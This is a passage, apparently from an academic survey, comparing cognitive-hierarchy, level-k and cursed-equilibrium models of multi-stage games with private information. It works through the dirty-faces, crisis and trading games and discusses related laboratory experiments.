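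A level-3 store can exploit this. It thinks about 71% of competitors are level 2 and would stay out after seeing a fight, which would give the store 10 instead of 4. Fighting lowers its payoff by 4 now and raises it by about 4.2 on average for each later competitor. It therefore fights early in the game so that competitors will mistake it for a player who chooses at random. Economists had explained such reputations by supposing that competitors are unsure of the store's payoffs, but here everyone knows the payoffs and is unsure only how the store thinks.

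### Why nothing is impossible and nobody is certainly rational

Every strategic player (level 1 or above) thinks the others may be level 0, and level-0 players take every action with positive probability. She therefore considers every sequence of moves possible from the start, so no history is off-path for her and Bayes' rule always gives her a belief. Kreps and Wilson had to imagine mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. Level-0 players have a similar effect, but their share does not shrink, and strategic players take them into account when they choose.

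These random players also determine what a player believes after a move that no strategic player would make. Suppose that in the crisis game no strategic player 1 would ever threaten. Under Kreps–Wilson consistency, player 2 could then hold any belief about whether a player 1 who threatens is strong. In the cognitive hierarchy, he must be level 0. Level-0 players threaten equally often whether strong or weak, so player 2 keeps her prior of 1/2.

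For the same reason, no strategic player is ever certain that the others are rational, so common knowledge of rationality never arises. Evidence can lower the probability a player assigns to an opponent being at level 0, but never to zero, though it can permanently rule out higher levels.

Believing that others reason less than they do can make even very sophisticated players depart from backward induction. In one of Lin and Palfrey's games, player 2 can secure 5 for herself or make a move that gives her at most 3. If she makes that move, player 1 can take 6 or let her choose between an ending that gives him 10 and her 2, and one that gives each of them 3. A rational player 2 would choose the 3, so player 1 should take the 6. But every strategic player 1 infers from her first move that she chooses at random, so he expects 6.5 from letting her choose and does so. This holds however rare random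 players are, although the rarer they are, the less often player 1 faces this choice.

### The dirty-faces game level by level

Any strategic player who sees a clean face claims in period 1, as in equilibrium. Strategic players of different levels therefore behave differently only when they see a dirty face, and even then none of them claims in period 1, because the guess would have a negative expected payoff.

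Suppose Ann is level 1 and sees that Bob's face is dirty. She thinks he claims or waits at random whatever he sees, so she learns nothing about her own face from his waiting. In every period, she assigns probability d to her face being dirty. Claiming has a negative expected payoff at that probability, so she never claims.

If Ann is level 2, she thinks that Bob is either level 0 or level 1. A level-1 Bob claims in period 1 if he sees that her face is clean. If he sees that it is dirty, he waits in every period, as she would at level 1. So if the game reaches period 2, three possibilities remain: Bob is level 0 and her face is dirty, Bob is level 0 and her face is clean, or Bob is level 1 and her face is dirty.

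With Poisson levels of mean 1.5, level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0, so give a level-0 Bob a weight of 1 and a level-1 Bob a weight of 1.5. Each period of waiting halves the weight of the level-0 Bob, because he had an even chance of claiming. At the start of period t, the weights on Ann's face are therefore

dirty: d[(1/2)ᵗ⁻¹ + 1.5]

clean: (1 − d)(1/2)ᵗ⁻¹.

In period 2 with d = 2/3, the weight on a dirty face is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and the weight on a clean one is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that her face is dirty is 4/3 divided by the sum of the weights, 3/2, or 0.89. The table continues the calculation to period 5, with α = 1/4. The payoffs are her expected payoffs from claiming in that period, before discounting.

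| Period | Probability that Bob is random | Probability that Ann's face is dirty | Expected payoff from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

In equilibrium, the probability that her face is dirty would be 1 from period 2 on. Here it rises gradually, because each further period of silence makes it less likely that Bob is playing randomly, and so makes his silence in period 1 stronger evidence that her face is dirty.

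Waiting makes a wrong claim less likely. If Bob plays randomly and her face is clean, he may also end the game first, which leaves her with 0 instead of a loss. But waiting shrinks the reward by the factor δ, and a random Bob may end the game before she claims a reward she would have won. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* likens her position to Abraham Wald's problem of sequential sampling, in which a statistician decides after each observation whether to stop and draw a conclusion or pay for another observation.

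The weights give the rule for period 2, provided the game can last at least three periods. If she claims at once, her expected payoff is proportional to

2dα − (1 − d)/2.

If she waits and claims in period 3, the weight on a dirty face falls to 1.75d and the weight on a clean one to (1 − d)/4, which already allows for the chance that Bob ends the game first. Her payoff is then proportional to

δ[1.75dα − (1 − d)/4].

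Dividing both by 1 − d replaces dα/(1 − d) with ᾱ, and claiming at once is at least as good if

2ᾱ − 1/2 ≥ δ(1.75ᾱ − 1/4), or ᾱ ≥ (2 − δ)/(8 − 7δ).

She needs to make only the comparison with period 3, not with later periods. The threshold is 0.37 when δ is 0.6, 0.5 when δ is 0.8 and 0.78 when δ is 0.95. The threshold approaches 1 as δ does, so a player who loses almost nothing by delay almost always waits.

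In the example in the table, ᾱ is 1/2. If δ is 0.6, claiming in period 2 gives Ann 0.11, and waiting a period gives her 0.6 × 5/6 × 0.17, or about 0.08, where 5/6 is the chance that Bob does not end the game, so she claims. If δ is 0.95, waiting is worth 0.13 in period 2, so she waits. Waiting is still slightly better in period 3, but claiming is slightly better in period 4, so she claims two periods later than in equilibrium.

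Players above level 2 face the same kind of problem but believe a smaller share of their opponents play randomly. They claim no later than level 2 does, but not always in period 2. With these parameters and δ at 0.95, a player of very high level, whose beliefs about the population are almost exactly right, is only 94% sure in period 2 that her face is dirty, so she waits until period 3 to claim. For every level from 2 up, raising ᾱ never delays the claim and raising δ never brings it forward, whereas equilibrium play depends on neither parameter.

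As the mean of the Poisson distribution grows without limit, the predictions for this game approach equilibrium, but this is not true of every game. Lin and Palfrey construct one in which no strategic player ever follows the path of the subgame-perfect equilibrium, however rare level-0 players are. Low-level players do not find following that path profitable, so players one level up do not either, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

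### Several opponents and related types

*Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* proves that in multi-stage games where everyone sees every action and types are independent at the start, each player's beliefs about her different opponents remain independent of one another. When Ann sees Bob act, she updates her beliefs about Bob's type and level but not her beliefs about a third player.

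The result depends on seeing who did what. In a three-player example of Lin and Palfrey's, players 1 and 2 each go left or right, and player 3 moves only if they chose differently, without learning who went which way. Level-1 players in either role go right, so a level-2 player 3 who gets to move knows that the other two are not both level 1. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, she thinks each of them is level 1 with probability 0.375. If she learned that player 1 was level 1, she would be certain that player 2 had chosen at random. Kreps and Ramey thought that a surprised player might reasonably hold correlated beliefs like these, but here they follow from Bayes' rule without any surprise.

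Players' types may also be correlated from the start of the game. Suppose a trader with good news thinks that her rival has good news too with probability 0.8. An analyst can replace this game with one in which the trader thinks good and bad news equally likely, and multiply her payoffs by 0.8 in the cases where the rival has good news and by 0.2 where he has bad news. Every expected payoff is then half of what it was, so her best action is the same. The analyst does the same for each type of each player. The paper proves that this changes no player's strategy at any level, so theorists can assume independent types without losing generality. The same adjustment works for every level because types and levels are independent, so an opponent's level gives no information about his type.

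### Giving the opponent as much credit as possible

Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, solve the problem of the surprised level-k player differently. In their theory, *strong level-k thinking*, level-1 players have a fixed belief about how others behave, often that every strategy is equally likely. At each information set, a level-k player believes that her opponents have the highest level below k that could have brought play there. If no level fits, she returns to the level-1 belief. The theory has no actual level-0 players, since random behaviour exists only in players' beliefs about others.

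Both theories let players learn about levels during play, but their predictions differ in the dirty-faces game. Under strong level-k thinking, a level-2 Ann who sees a dirty face believes Bob is level 1. A level-1 player who sees a dirty face would wait, so if Bob waits, she has no reason to lower her estimate of his level and concludes that her own face is dirty. She claims in period 2, as in equilibrium, whatever the reward or the cost of delay. Higher levels do the same, and level 1 never claims. The dynamic cognitive hierarchy also allows claims in periods 3, 4 and 5, with timing that depends on δ and ᾱ. An experiment that varies these parameters can therefore distinguish the two theories.

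The two models agree when no strategic level can explain a move. In the game where player 1 can take 6 or let player 2 choose, a strong level-k player 1 also finds that player 2's earlier move doesn't fit level 1 or any higher level, goes back to believing that she moves at random, and gambles.

The disagreement is about how readily a player should explain an action as noise. Schipper and Zhou follow Battigalli's best-rationalization principle, by which a player looks for the most sophisticated explanation that fits. They think a theory that always allows for random players limits this kind of reasoning, though they do not regard that as a defect. In their view, the cognitive hierarchy may suit settings where people have been able to learn how common each level is, and strong level-k thinking may suit unfamiliar ones. This division is reasonable, but strong level-k thinking requires players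 to be very confident in their beliefs. A level-2 Ann risks losing 1 because she is certain that Bob is not careless, although she has just met him.

### Limited levels without limited minds

In the usual interpretation of level-k models, people stop reasoning because they can go no further. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, derives the same behaviour from players with unlimited reasoning ability. In her model, a level is private information, like a type, and implies nothing about ability. The model restricts what each level believes. A level-k player thinks that her opponent has some lower level, assigns the lower levels their true relative frequencies, and expects level 0 to choose at random. These restrictions are common knowledge.

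Liu also assumes that players are rational and have *common strong belief in rationality*, which means that they strongly believe in each other's rationality, strongly believe that the others do so too, and so on. She proves that her assumptions almost always produce the same behaviour as the dynamic cognitive hierarchy in two-person games where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The exceptions are games with exact payoff ties, because the cognitive hierarchy makes indifferent players randomise evenly and Liu's assumptions do not. The theorem does not cover the dirty-faces game, where players move simultaneously and have private information about faces.

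In this model, a level-k player needs at most k steps of reasoning. A level-1 player can only believe that her opponent plays randomly, so she settles her choice in one step. A level-2 player cares only about levels 0 and 1, so she settles hers in two. She could reason further, but she would learn nothing she considers relevant.

Liu gives level-0 players a payoff of 0 whatever happens, so choosing at random is rational for them. This resolves the apparent conflict between assuming common belief in rationality and arriving at a model in which common knowledge of rationality never arises. A player's doubt about whether her opponent thinks becomes a doubt about whether his payoff depends on the outcome.

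Liu also shows that, for games with simultaneous moves, a cognitive hierarchy is an equilibrium of a larger game in which levels are types. But the players in that game do not have a common prior. Each player is sure that their own level is the higher one, and differences in information could not produce both beliefs from the same prior.

If Liu is right, we cannot tell from choices in these games whether someone who behaves like level 2 is unable to think further or merely believes that her opponent does not. The difference would show if she learned that she faced an expert, because she should then behave like a higher level if she can think further, but could not otherwise.

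### Where the random players and the levels come from

Every prediction of a cognitive hierarchy depends on how level 0 behaves, which the theory assumes but does not explain. Schipper and Zhou call this assumption "necessarily ad hoc", including in their own theory. They prove that for any rationalizable action in a simultaneous game, some starting belief makes it a level-1 choice. In the crisis game, a weak player 1 at level 1 will bluff if level 0 always concedes but not if level 0 always escalates, so a researcher who could choose level 0 after seeing the data could explain either behavior.

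Lin and Palfrey reply that equal probabilities apply in the same way to every game, so researchers cannot adapt the assumption to suit the result. The assumption is also a neutral guess about people who do not think strategically, and it ensures that every history is possible. Other researchers have let level 0 choose whatever stands out or feels instinctive, or avoid the actions with the worst possible outcomes. These assumptions may be more realistic, but they need a separate argument for each game. Oddly, equal probabilities also mean that the predictions can change if players choose a complete plan at the start, because level 0 then chooses at random among plans instead of among actions at each turn.

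In the dirty-faces game, the assumption about how level-0 players behave affects how sure a level-2 Ann is in period 2 that her face is dirty. She is 89% sure if a level-0 Bob waits half the time. She would be 84% sure if he waited 90% of the time, and 97% sure if he waited 10% of the time. Her confidence still rises, but the period in which she claims may change because it depends on small differences in expected payoff.

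Another criticism is that the model treats a person's level as given, although people presumably think harder when more is at stake. Lin and Palfrey point to work by Alaoui and Penta, in which players weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against the effort it takes. That work covers two-person games with complete information, and Lin and Palfrey do not build it into their model. Liu instead derives the depth of reasoning from what players believe about each other, but the levels that determine those beliefs are still taken as given.

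Lin and Palfrey also acknowledge that level-k models suit people who are playing a game for the first time, whereas subjects in most experiments play the same game repeatedly. In their model, players learn about opponents within a single play and carry nothing over to the next. Ho and Su instead model players who revise their beliefs and choose a new level between plays but do not learn within a play.

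Another problem is that players in the model draw extreme conclusions. One plainly bad move convinces them that an opponent plays at random, although he might be a careful player who made a mistake. Lin and Palfrey suggest making strategic players' choices noisy, as in AQRE, so that no level is ever ruled out. Suppose a level-1 Bob who sees a clean face forgets to claim 10% of the time. A level-2 Ann would then be 86% sure in period 2 that her face is dirty, down from 89%, because Bob might have forgotten to claim.

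## Models in which players misread what actions reveal

A player may know how often others take each action but overlook how those actions depend on the others' private information. In the standard example, bidders in an auction have different estimates of what an object is worth to all of them. The winner usually has the most optimistic estimate, and a bidder who does not allow for this pays too much. Economists call this mistake the winner's curse. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) presents a general model of it for games with private information.

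In Eyster and Rabin's simplest example, a buyer can purchase a used car for $1,000. The seller knows whether it is a lemon, which is worth nothing to either of them, or a good car, which is worth $2,000 to him and $3,000 to the buyer. The buyer thinks the two are equally likely. Both announce at the same time whether they want to trade, and the sale goes through only if both do. The seller will agree only if the car is a lemon, so the buyer should refuse. A fully cursed buyer knows that the seller agrees half the time, but acts as if he were equally likely to agree whether the car is good or a lemon. She therefore values the car at $1,500 and agrees to trade, but the sale goes through only when the car is a lemon.

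Cursedness can be partial. Write σ(a | θ) for the probability that an opponent of type θ takes action a, and σ̄(a) for the average of these probabilities over types, weighted by the player's beliefs about types. A player whose degree of cursedness is χ, a number between 0 and 1, acts as if type θ took action a with probability

χσ̄(a) + (1 − χ)σ(a | θ).

At χ = 0 she sees the others' strategies correctly, and at χ = 1 she ignores how their actions depend on their types. The car buyer expects a car that the seller agrees to sell to be worth $1,500χ, so she buys if χ exceeds 2/3. In a *cursed equilibrium*, every player best responds to this distorted view of the others' strategies. Averaging the distorted probabilities over types still gives σ̄(a), so a player is right about how often others take each action and wrong only about which types take it.

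The mistake matters only if a player's payoff depends on other people's information. When it does not, as in an auction where each bidder knows what the object is worth to her, Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed equilibria are the same as Bayesian Nash equilibria, the Nash equilibria of games with private information.

### The trading game

Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, use a trading game from Eyster and Rabin to show where this model works and where it fails. Chance picks one of three equally likely states. Two players then decide at the same time whether to accept a trade, which happens only if both accept. Without a trade, both get 0.

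| State | Player 1's payoff from trade | Player 2's payoff from trade | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

Player 1 accepts unless he knows the state is 3. Player 2 declines in state 1. If she knows only that the state is 2 or 3, she should reason that player 1 would decline in state 3, so accepting can lead to a trade only in state 2, where she loses 1. She should therefore decline, and there is no trade in any Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

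A fully cursed player 2 knows that player 1 accepts half the time when the state is 2 or 3, but treats his choice as unrelated to which of the two it is. She assigns probability 1/4 to a trade in state 2, 1/4 to a trade in state 3 and 1/2 to no trade. Her expected payoff from accepting is

¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 3 + ½ × 0 = ½,

so she accepts. In fact trades happen only in state 2, and accepting gives her −1/2 on average. A partly cursed player 2 expects χ − 1/2 and accepts if χ is above 1/2.

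In a second version of the trading game, player 1 decides first, and player 2 chooses after seeing him accept. She no longer has to imagine his acceptance, and she may well realise that he would have declined in state 3. Cursed equilibrium still predicts that she accepts, because it applies to a game written as one simultaneous choice of complete plans, and the two versions are identical when written that way. Eyster and Rabin themselves thought such predictions implausible, because people are probably less likely to ignore what an action reveals once they have seen the action.

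The prediction also depends on how the analyst writes the game down. Suppose a third player, who gets the same payoff whatever happens, picks the state instead of chance. This changes nothing for the two traders, but the state is now an action rather than a type. Players in a cursed equilibrium neglect only the link between other players' actions and their types, so the model now predicts no trade. Eyster and Rabin called this unequal treatment "intuitively and psychologically wrong".

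### Cursed sequential equilibrium

*Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the model to multi-stage games in which players see all past actions, applying the misperception afresh at each stage. A *cursed sequential equilibrium* (CSE) is an assessment in which, at each information set, a player averages the others' strategies over types, using her current beliefs about those types. She puts weight χ on this average and 1 − χ on the true strategies, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the others played this mixture, and makes the best choice given the resulting beliefs. Off-path beliefs must satisfy a matching version of Kreps–Wilson consistency. With χ = 0, a CSE is a sequential equilibrium.

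The updating rule has a simple form. If μ(θ) is the player's old belief that her opponent's type is θ, her new belief after seeing action a is

μ(θ) × [χσ̄(a) + (1 − χ)σ(a | θ)] / σ̄(a) = χμ(θ) + (1 − χ) × μ(θ)σ(a | θ) / σ̄(a).

The last fraction is the Bayesian posterior, so a cursed player's new belief is a weighted average, with weight χ on her old belief and 1 − χ on that posterior.

Fong and colleagues illustrate the rule with a broadcaster who knows whether the state of the world is good or bad. The two states are equally likely. He earns 1 for each truthful announcement and nothing for a false one, so he always tells the truth. He announces the state, a first listener chooses In or Out, he announces it again, and a second listener chooses. A listener earns 0 from Out, and from In earns α (between 0 and 1) if the state is good and −1 if it is bad.

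Anyone who thought through the broadcaster's incentives would be certain of the state after one announcement. A cursed listener who hears "good" believes it with probability

χ × ½ + (1 − χ) × 1 = 1 − 0.5χ.

The second announcement contains no new information, but since she took in only part of the first, it raises her belief to 1 − 0.5χ². If α is 1/4 and χ is 1/2, the first listener is 75% sure that the state is good, expects −0.06 from In, and stays out. The second is 87.5% sure, expects 0.09, and goes in. With more announcements, a partly cursed listener would approach certainty, while a fully cursed one would remain at 50%.

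The same rule produces gradual learning in the dirty-faces game. Suppose Ann sees that Bob's face is dirty, and he keeps waiting. If Bob's strategy is to claim at once when he sees a clean face and wait when he sees a dirty one, her probability in period t that her own face is dirty is 1 − (1 − d)χᵗ⁻¹. With d = 2/3 and χ = 1/2, it rises from 0.67 in period 1 to 0.83, 0.92 and 0.96 in the next three periods. A level-2 Ann in a cognitive hierarchy also learns gradually, but because she suspects that Bob chooses at random, whereas a cursed Ann does so because she does not fully connect his choice with the face he sees.

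Partial updating also limits what a player can believe after an unexpected action, because the probability she assigns to each type is always at least χ times what it was one stage earlier. Fong and colleagues consider a sender who has one of two types, the first with probability 1/4, and who sends message A or B. In one sequential equilibrium both types send B, which requires a receiver who sees A to assign the first type a probability of at least 1/3. Kreps–Wilson consistency allows any belief after A, but a cursed receiver must assign the second type at least ¾χ, so this equilibrium fails if χ is above 8/9.

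In CSE, cursedness matters even when nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's type, because a player who learns too slowly about an opponent's type will misjudge what the opponent does next. But CSE does not solve the problem with the trading game. After seeing player 1 accept, a cursed player 2 believes that the state is 2 with probability 1 − χ/2. She accepts if χ is above 1/2, the same condition as when she could not see his choice.

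### Sequential cursed equilibrium

In Cohen and Li's *sequential cursed equilibrium* (SCE), players learn correctly from actions they have observed. When they think about actions they have not observed, they neglect how those actions depend on what the other player knows.

Jehiel's *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (2005) introduced the idea that players bundle an opponent's situations together and learn only the average behaviour in each bundle. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026), Jehiel argues that people are likely to rely on such coarse statistics in complex environments, where they could not collect enough evidence to correct every conceivable mistake. Bundling all of an opponent's types together gives a fully cursed equilibrium. *The partially cursed and the analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2009) shows that partially cursed equilibria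 also correspond to analogy-based ones.

Predictions in Jehiel's approach depend on the choice of bundles. Cohen and Li derive the bundles from the structure of the game, making them as large as possible while ensuring that each could be an information set. The same player must move at every position in a bundle, with the same actions available, and merging the positions must not make anyone forget what she knew or did. Positions where chance moves are never bundled together.

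Suppose player i is at information set I and is thinking about what player j does at information set J. Write P(J) for the bundle that contains J. Player i's cursed conjecture about the probability of action a is

σ̄ⱼ(a | J) = Pr(j takes a in P(J) | play reaches both I and P(J)),

calculated from the strategies that the players actually use. It is the average frequency of a across the bundle, counting only cases that fit what player i has seen. A partly cursed player puts weight φ on this conjecture and 1 − φ on the correct one. Where the formula would divide by zero, small mistakes settle the conjecture, as they do in sequential equilibrium.

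In the simultaneous trading game, player 2 has not seen player 1's choice, so she conjectures that he accepts half the time in either state. She accepts the trade, as in cursed equilibrium. If she moves second, she reaches her information set only after he has accepted, which rules out state 3, so she declines. The prediction is the same whether chance or an indifferent third player picks the state. In the broadcaster example, both listeners are certain after the first announcement, whatever the value of φ.

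Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium differs mainly in that its averages do not change as the game unfolds. With the same bundles, it therefore predicts trade even when player 2 sees player 1 accept.

Making the bundles as large as possible creates its own problem. Suppose player 1 chooses B or R, and player 2 sees his choice and answers b or r. After B, both get 2 if she answers b and 0 if she answers r. After R, both get 1 if she answers r, and she gets less than 1 if she answers b. There is no private information, and player 1 chooses B under backward induction. But Fong and colleagues point out that SCE also allows him to choose R. When player 2 answers R with r, a cursed player 1 thinks that with probability φ she would answer B with r too. He then expects 2(1 − φ) from B and 1 from R, so R is optimal for him if φ is at least 1/2.

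If player 2's answers have different names after B and after R, the two positions fall into separate bundles and this equilibrium disappears. People may well underestimate how much others will respond to their moves, but it would be odd if this depended on the labels. Cohen and Li have proposed a variant that avoids the problem. CSE also avoids it, because its players always understand that others respond to public moves, and because it coincides with sequential equilibrium when there is no private information.

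### The crisis game with a cursed player 2

In the crisis game, only player 2 is cursed under either model. This holds under CSE because only player 1 has private information, and under SCE because player 2 has a single information set, which leaves player 1 nothing to average over. A strong player 1 still threatens. If player 2 then escalates, a strong player 1 attacks and a weak one backs down. The remaining questions are how often a weak player 1 threatens and how player 2 responds.

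A fully cursed player 2 in a CSE learns nothing from a threat, so she still thinks her opponent is strong with probability 1/2. She also believes that each type would attack with probability 1/2. She therefore expects escalating to give her −1/2 against a strong opponent (the average of −2 and 1) and 3/2 against a weak one (the average of 2 and 1). Her overall expected payoff from escalating is 1/2, which is better than the −1 from conceding, so she always escalates. Weak opponents foresee this and keep the status quo, so only strong ones threaten, and player 2 loses 2 whenever she escalates.

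This cannot happen under SCE, for the same reason as in sequential equilibrium: a threat would prove strength, and player 2 would concede. So the weak type must threaten with some probability p between 0 and 1, and player 2's belief that her opponent is strong is the correct μ = 1/(1 + p). Her mistake concerns stage 3, where she thinks that either type would attack with probability μ. Escalating gives her an expected 1 − 3μ against a strong opponent and 1 + μ against a weak one, or on average

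μ(1 − 3μ) + (1 − μ)(1 + μ) = 1 + μ − 4μ².

She is indifferent when this equals −1, which gives μ = (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84. Then p = 1/μ − 1, or about 0.19. Player 2 escalates half the time, as in sequential equilibrium, because that still leaves the weak type indifferent.

| | Sequential equilibrium | Fully cursed CSE | Fully cursed SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the weak type threatens | 50% | never | 19% |
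| How often player 2 escalates after a threat | 50% | always | 50% |
| Player 2's belief that a threatening opponent is strong | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| True probability that he is strong | 0.67 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Player 2's average payoff in the whole game | −0.75 | −1 | −0.75 |

The weak type bluffs less under SCE because player 2 overestimates her payoff from escalating. She thinks that weak opponents might attack by mistake, which would give her 2, and that strong ones might back down. A larger share of threats must therefore be genuine before she is willing to concede. Her mistake does not lower her average payoff, because she faces fewer threats, which exactly offsets her lower payoff against each one.

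Partial cursedness changes the two solutions differently. Under CSE, the weak type's rate of threatening falls from 50% to zero as χ rises to about 0.454, while player 2 keeps escalating half the time. Above that value, the fully cursed solution holds. Under SCE, the rate falls smoothly to 19% as φ rises to 1. If weak players threatened 19% of the time and player 2 escalated half the time, a CSE with χ of about 0.3 and a fully cursed SCE would fit the choices equally well. But player 2 would put the probability of a strong opponent at 0.74 under the CSE and 0.84 under the SCE.

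### Misjudging strategies or failing to infer

Unlike the cognitive hierarchy model, all these models define equilibrium as a fixed point. Cursed players' expectations depend on what the others actually do, so the models keep part of mutual consistency. How much they keep depends on how one describes the players' mistake.

Fong, Lin and Palfrey describe CSE's players in two ways. In the first, players apply Bayes' rule to misperceived strategies. In the second, they know the true strategies but update too little, which would make cursedness a failure of Bayesian inference and leave mutual consistency intact. As the weighted average shows, both descriptions lead to the same beliefs about types, so no one could tell from those beliefs which description is right.

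But they are not equivalent when a player must also forecast what comes next. Suppose player 2 in the crisis game updated too little but knew the true strategies, including that strong opponents attack and weak ones back down. She would escalate if she put the probability that her opponent was strong below 2/3. If only strong opponents threatened, that probability would be 1 − χ/2 after a threat, so χ would have to be above 2/3 for her to always escalate. Under CSE, a χ of 0.454 is enough, because she also misjudges what each type will do in stage 3.

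Players in a CSE also do not always know average behaviour, unlike players in a cursed equilibrium. The fully cursed player 2 expects half of the opponents who threaten her to attack if she escalates, when in fact all of them do. Fong, Lin and Palfrey acknowledge that players in their model are generally wrong about average strategies. In later stages, a player averages over types using beliefs that earlier mistakes have distorted.

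It would be even less accurate to call SCE a failure of Bayesian inference, at least where players see every action. Under SCE, player 2 draws the right conclusion from the threat and correctly expects 84% of threatening opponents to attack. Her only mistake is about which of them will attack, and that is strictly speaking a failure of mutual consistency.

Eyster and Rabin did not want readers to take the distorted strategies too literally. In their account, a cursed player fails to think through how her opponent uses his information, rather than working out his best strategy and then supposing that he fails to find it. An experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa, in which subjects bid against computers that copied the subjects' earlier bids, also counts against the literal reading.

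Eyster and Rabin also suggested how players might learn average behaviour but nothing more. Suppose each new generation of bidders sees the bids in past auctions, but not what the bidders knew or what the objects turned out to be worth. If they ignore the other bidders' incentives, they will know how people bid but remain fully cursed. This resembles the example of Dekel and colleagues, in which player C sees how often R takes each action but never learns which type took it. Eyster and Rabin doubted that a similar story could justify partial cursedness, and defended their model mainly on the grounds that it fits data from many settings with a single parameter.

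### Cursed reasoning without equilibrium

The learning explanation requires players who are experienced enough to know how others behave but have not noticed that they are losing money. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) starts from this tension. Beginners often fall for the winner's curse but can hardly know how others will play, and the curse tends to weaken as players gain the experience that might teach them this. Cohen and Li quote Drew Fudenberg's conclusion that the winner's curse is "not an equilibrium phenomenon".

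Their solution applies Bernheim and Pearce's procedure to cursed players. An action is a *cursed response* if it is the best choice for a player who has some forecast of how each type of opponent will act, but who treats the opponent's action as unrelated to the state of the world when working out her own payoff. The analyst starts with every available action, removes those that are not a cursed response to any forecast, and repeats this with forecasts limited to the actions that remain. The actions that survive are *cursed rationalizable*. Players need not forecast correctly, but they do take account of each other's incentives.

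In one of their examples, the state is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 sees the state and gains by participating only if it is good. Player 2 does not see the state and decides whether to enter at the same time as player 1 chooses. Player 2 gets 0 by staying out. Entering gives player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 1 participates. If player 1 does not participate, entering gives player 2 −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad state.

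Player 2 can infer from player 1's incentives that he will be absent only in the bad state. Her expected payoff from entering is therefore ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½, and she should stay out. A cursed player 2 also expects him to be absent with probability ¼, but she treats his absence as equally likely in both states, so she thinks she would lose ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 on average if he were absent. She calculates her expected payoff from entering as ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = ¼, and enters.

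Level-k reasoning differs from cursed reasoning, although a level-1 player who thinks that every type of opponent chooses at random also makes a cursed response, since she believes that his action reveals nothing. From level 2 on, players infer correctly. In the entry game, a level-2 player 2 stays out whatever the analyst assumes about level 0, while a cursed player 2 enters no matter how many rounds of reasoning she does. Cohen and Li say that the bias in level-k models lies in the starting point, while the bias in their own model lies in each step.

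The procedure can give sharp predictions where ordinary rationalizability gives almost none. One example is the crisis game when each player chooses a complete plan at the start and both players are fully cursed. A strong player 1 never keeps the status quo, because threatening and then attacking always gives him more. Player 2 therefore expects a threat at least half the time. Since she does not connect plans with types, she values escalating at 0, the average of −2 and 2, against a plan to threaten and attack, and at 1 against a plan to threaten and back down. Conceding gives her −1 in both cases, so she escalates whatever she expects weak opponents to do. Weak opponents therefore keep the status quo. This is the fully cursed CSE outcome, but the procedure reaches it without assuming that players know how the others play.

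Dropping equilibrium can also allow more behaviour. Cohen and Li construct a betting game in which neither player bets in any cursed equilibrium, yet betting is cursed rationalizable. Equilibrium would require the forecasts that justify the bets to be true at the same time, and they cannot all be.

Cohen and Li draw evidence from a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. A buyer bids for a company worth 1.5 times as much to her as to the seller. The seller, played by a computer, is the only one who knows the company's value and accepts any bid that at least matches its value to the seller. A fully cursed buyer sees that a higher bid is more likely to succeed but overlooks that it also wins her more valuable companies. Depending on the range of possible values, she will bid too much, too little or the right amount.

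| Treatment | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Subjects' average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed buyers bid too much | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Cursed buyers bid too little | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The two predictions agree | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

To make predictions for this game, Cohen and Li must assume that players initially give every action of the opponent some probability, since a buyer who was sure of rejection could justify any bid. With this assumption, cursed rationalizability and cursed equilibrium predict the same bids, so the experiment cannot separate them. The pattern of errors does support cursedness, even if the subjects did not know what equilibrium play would be. The overbidding and underbidding are also evidence against a general taste for high bids, because the same mistake raises bids in some cases and lowers them in others.

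## What players do in games that require inference from actions

The buyers in Holt and Sherman's experiment faced a computerised seller. In most experiments on sequential equilibrium, people play against each other, so a subject must decide what another person's action reveals without knowing how that person thinks.

### Dirty faces

Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, tested the dirty-faces puzzle in the laboratory with students from Caltech and UCLA. When one of two faces was dirty, 87% of players responded rationally to what they saw. When both were dirty, only 53% of those who reached period 2 did so. Groups deviated from equilibrium more than individuals did, and Weber found some learning with repetition. According to *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, Colin Camerer took these results as a plausible upper bound on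 how far most people reason in such games, because Caltech selects students who are good at logic puzzles.

Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, objected that Weber's payoffs allow several equilibria because a correct claim paid the same in any period. Suppose Ann sees that Bob's face is clean, so she knows that hers is dirty. Bob sees a dirty face and will wait in period 1, so she loses nothing by waiting too and claiming in period 2. But if Bob expects her to do this, he learns nothing about his own face from her silence, so he should never claim when he sees a dirty face. If both players reason this way, their strategies are best replies to each other, so a subject who saw a dirty face and never claimed may have been playing an equilibrium.

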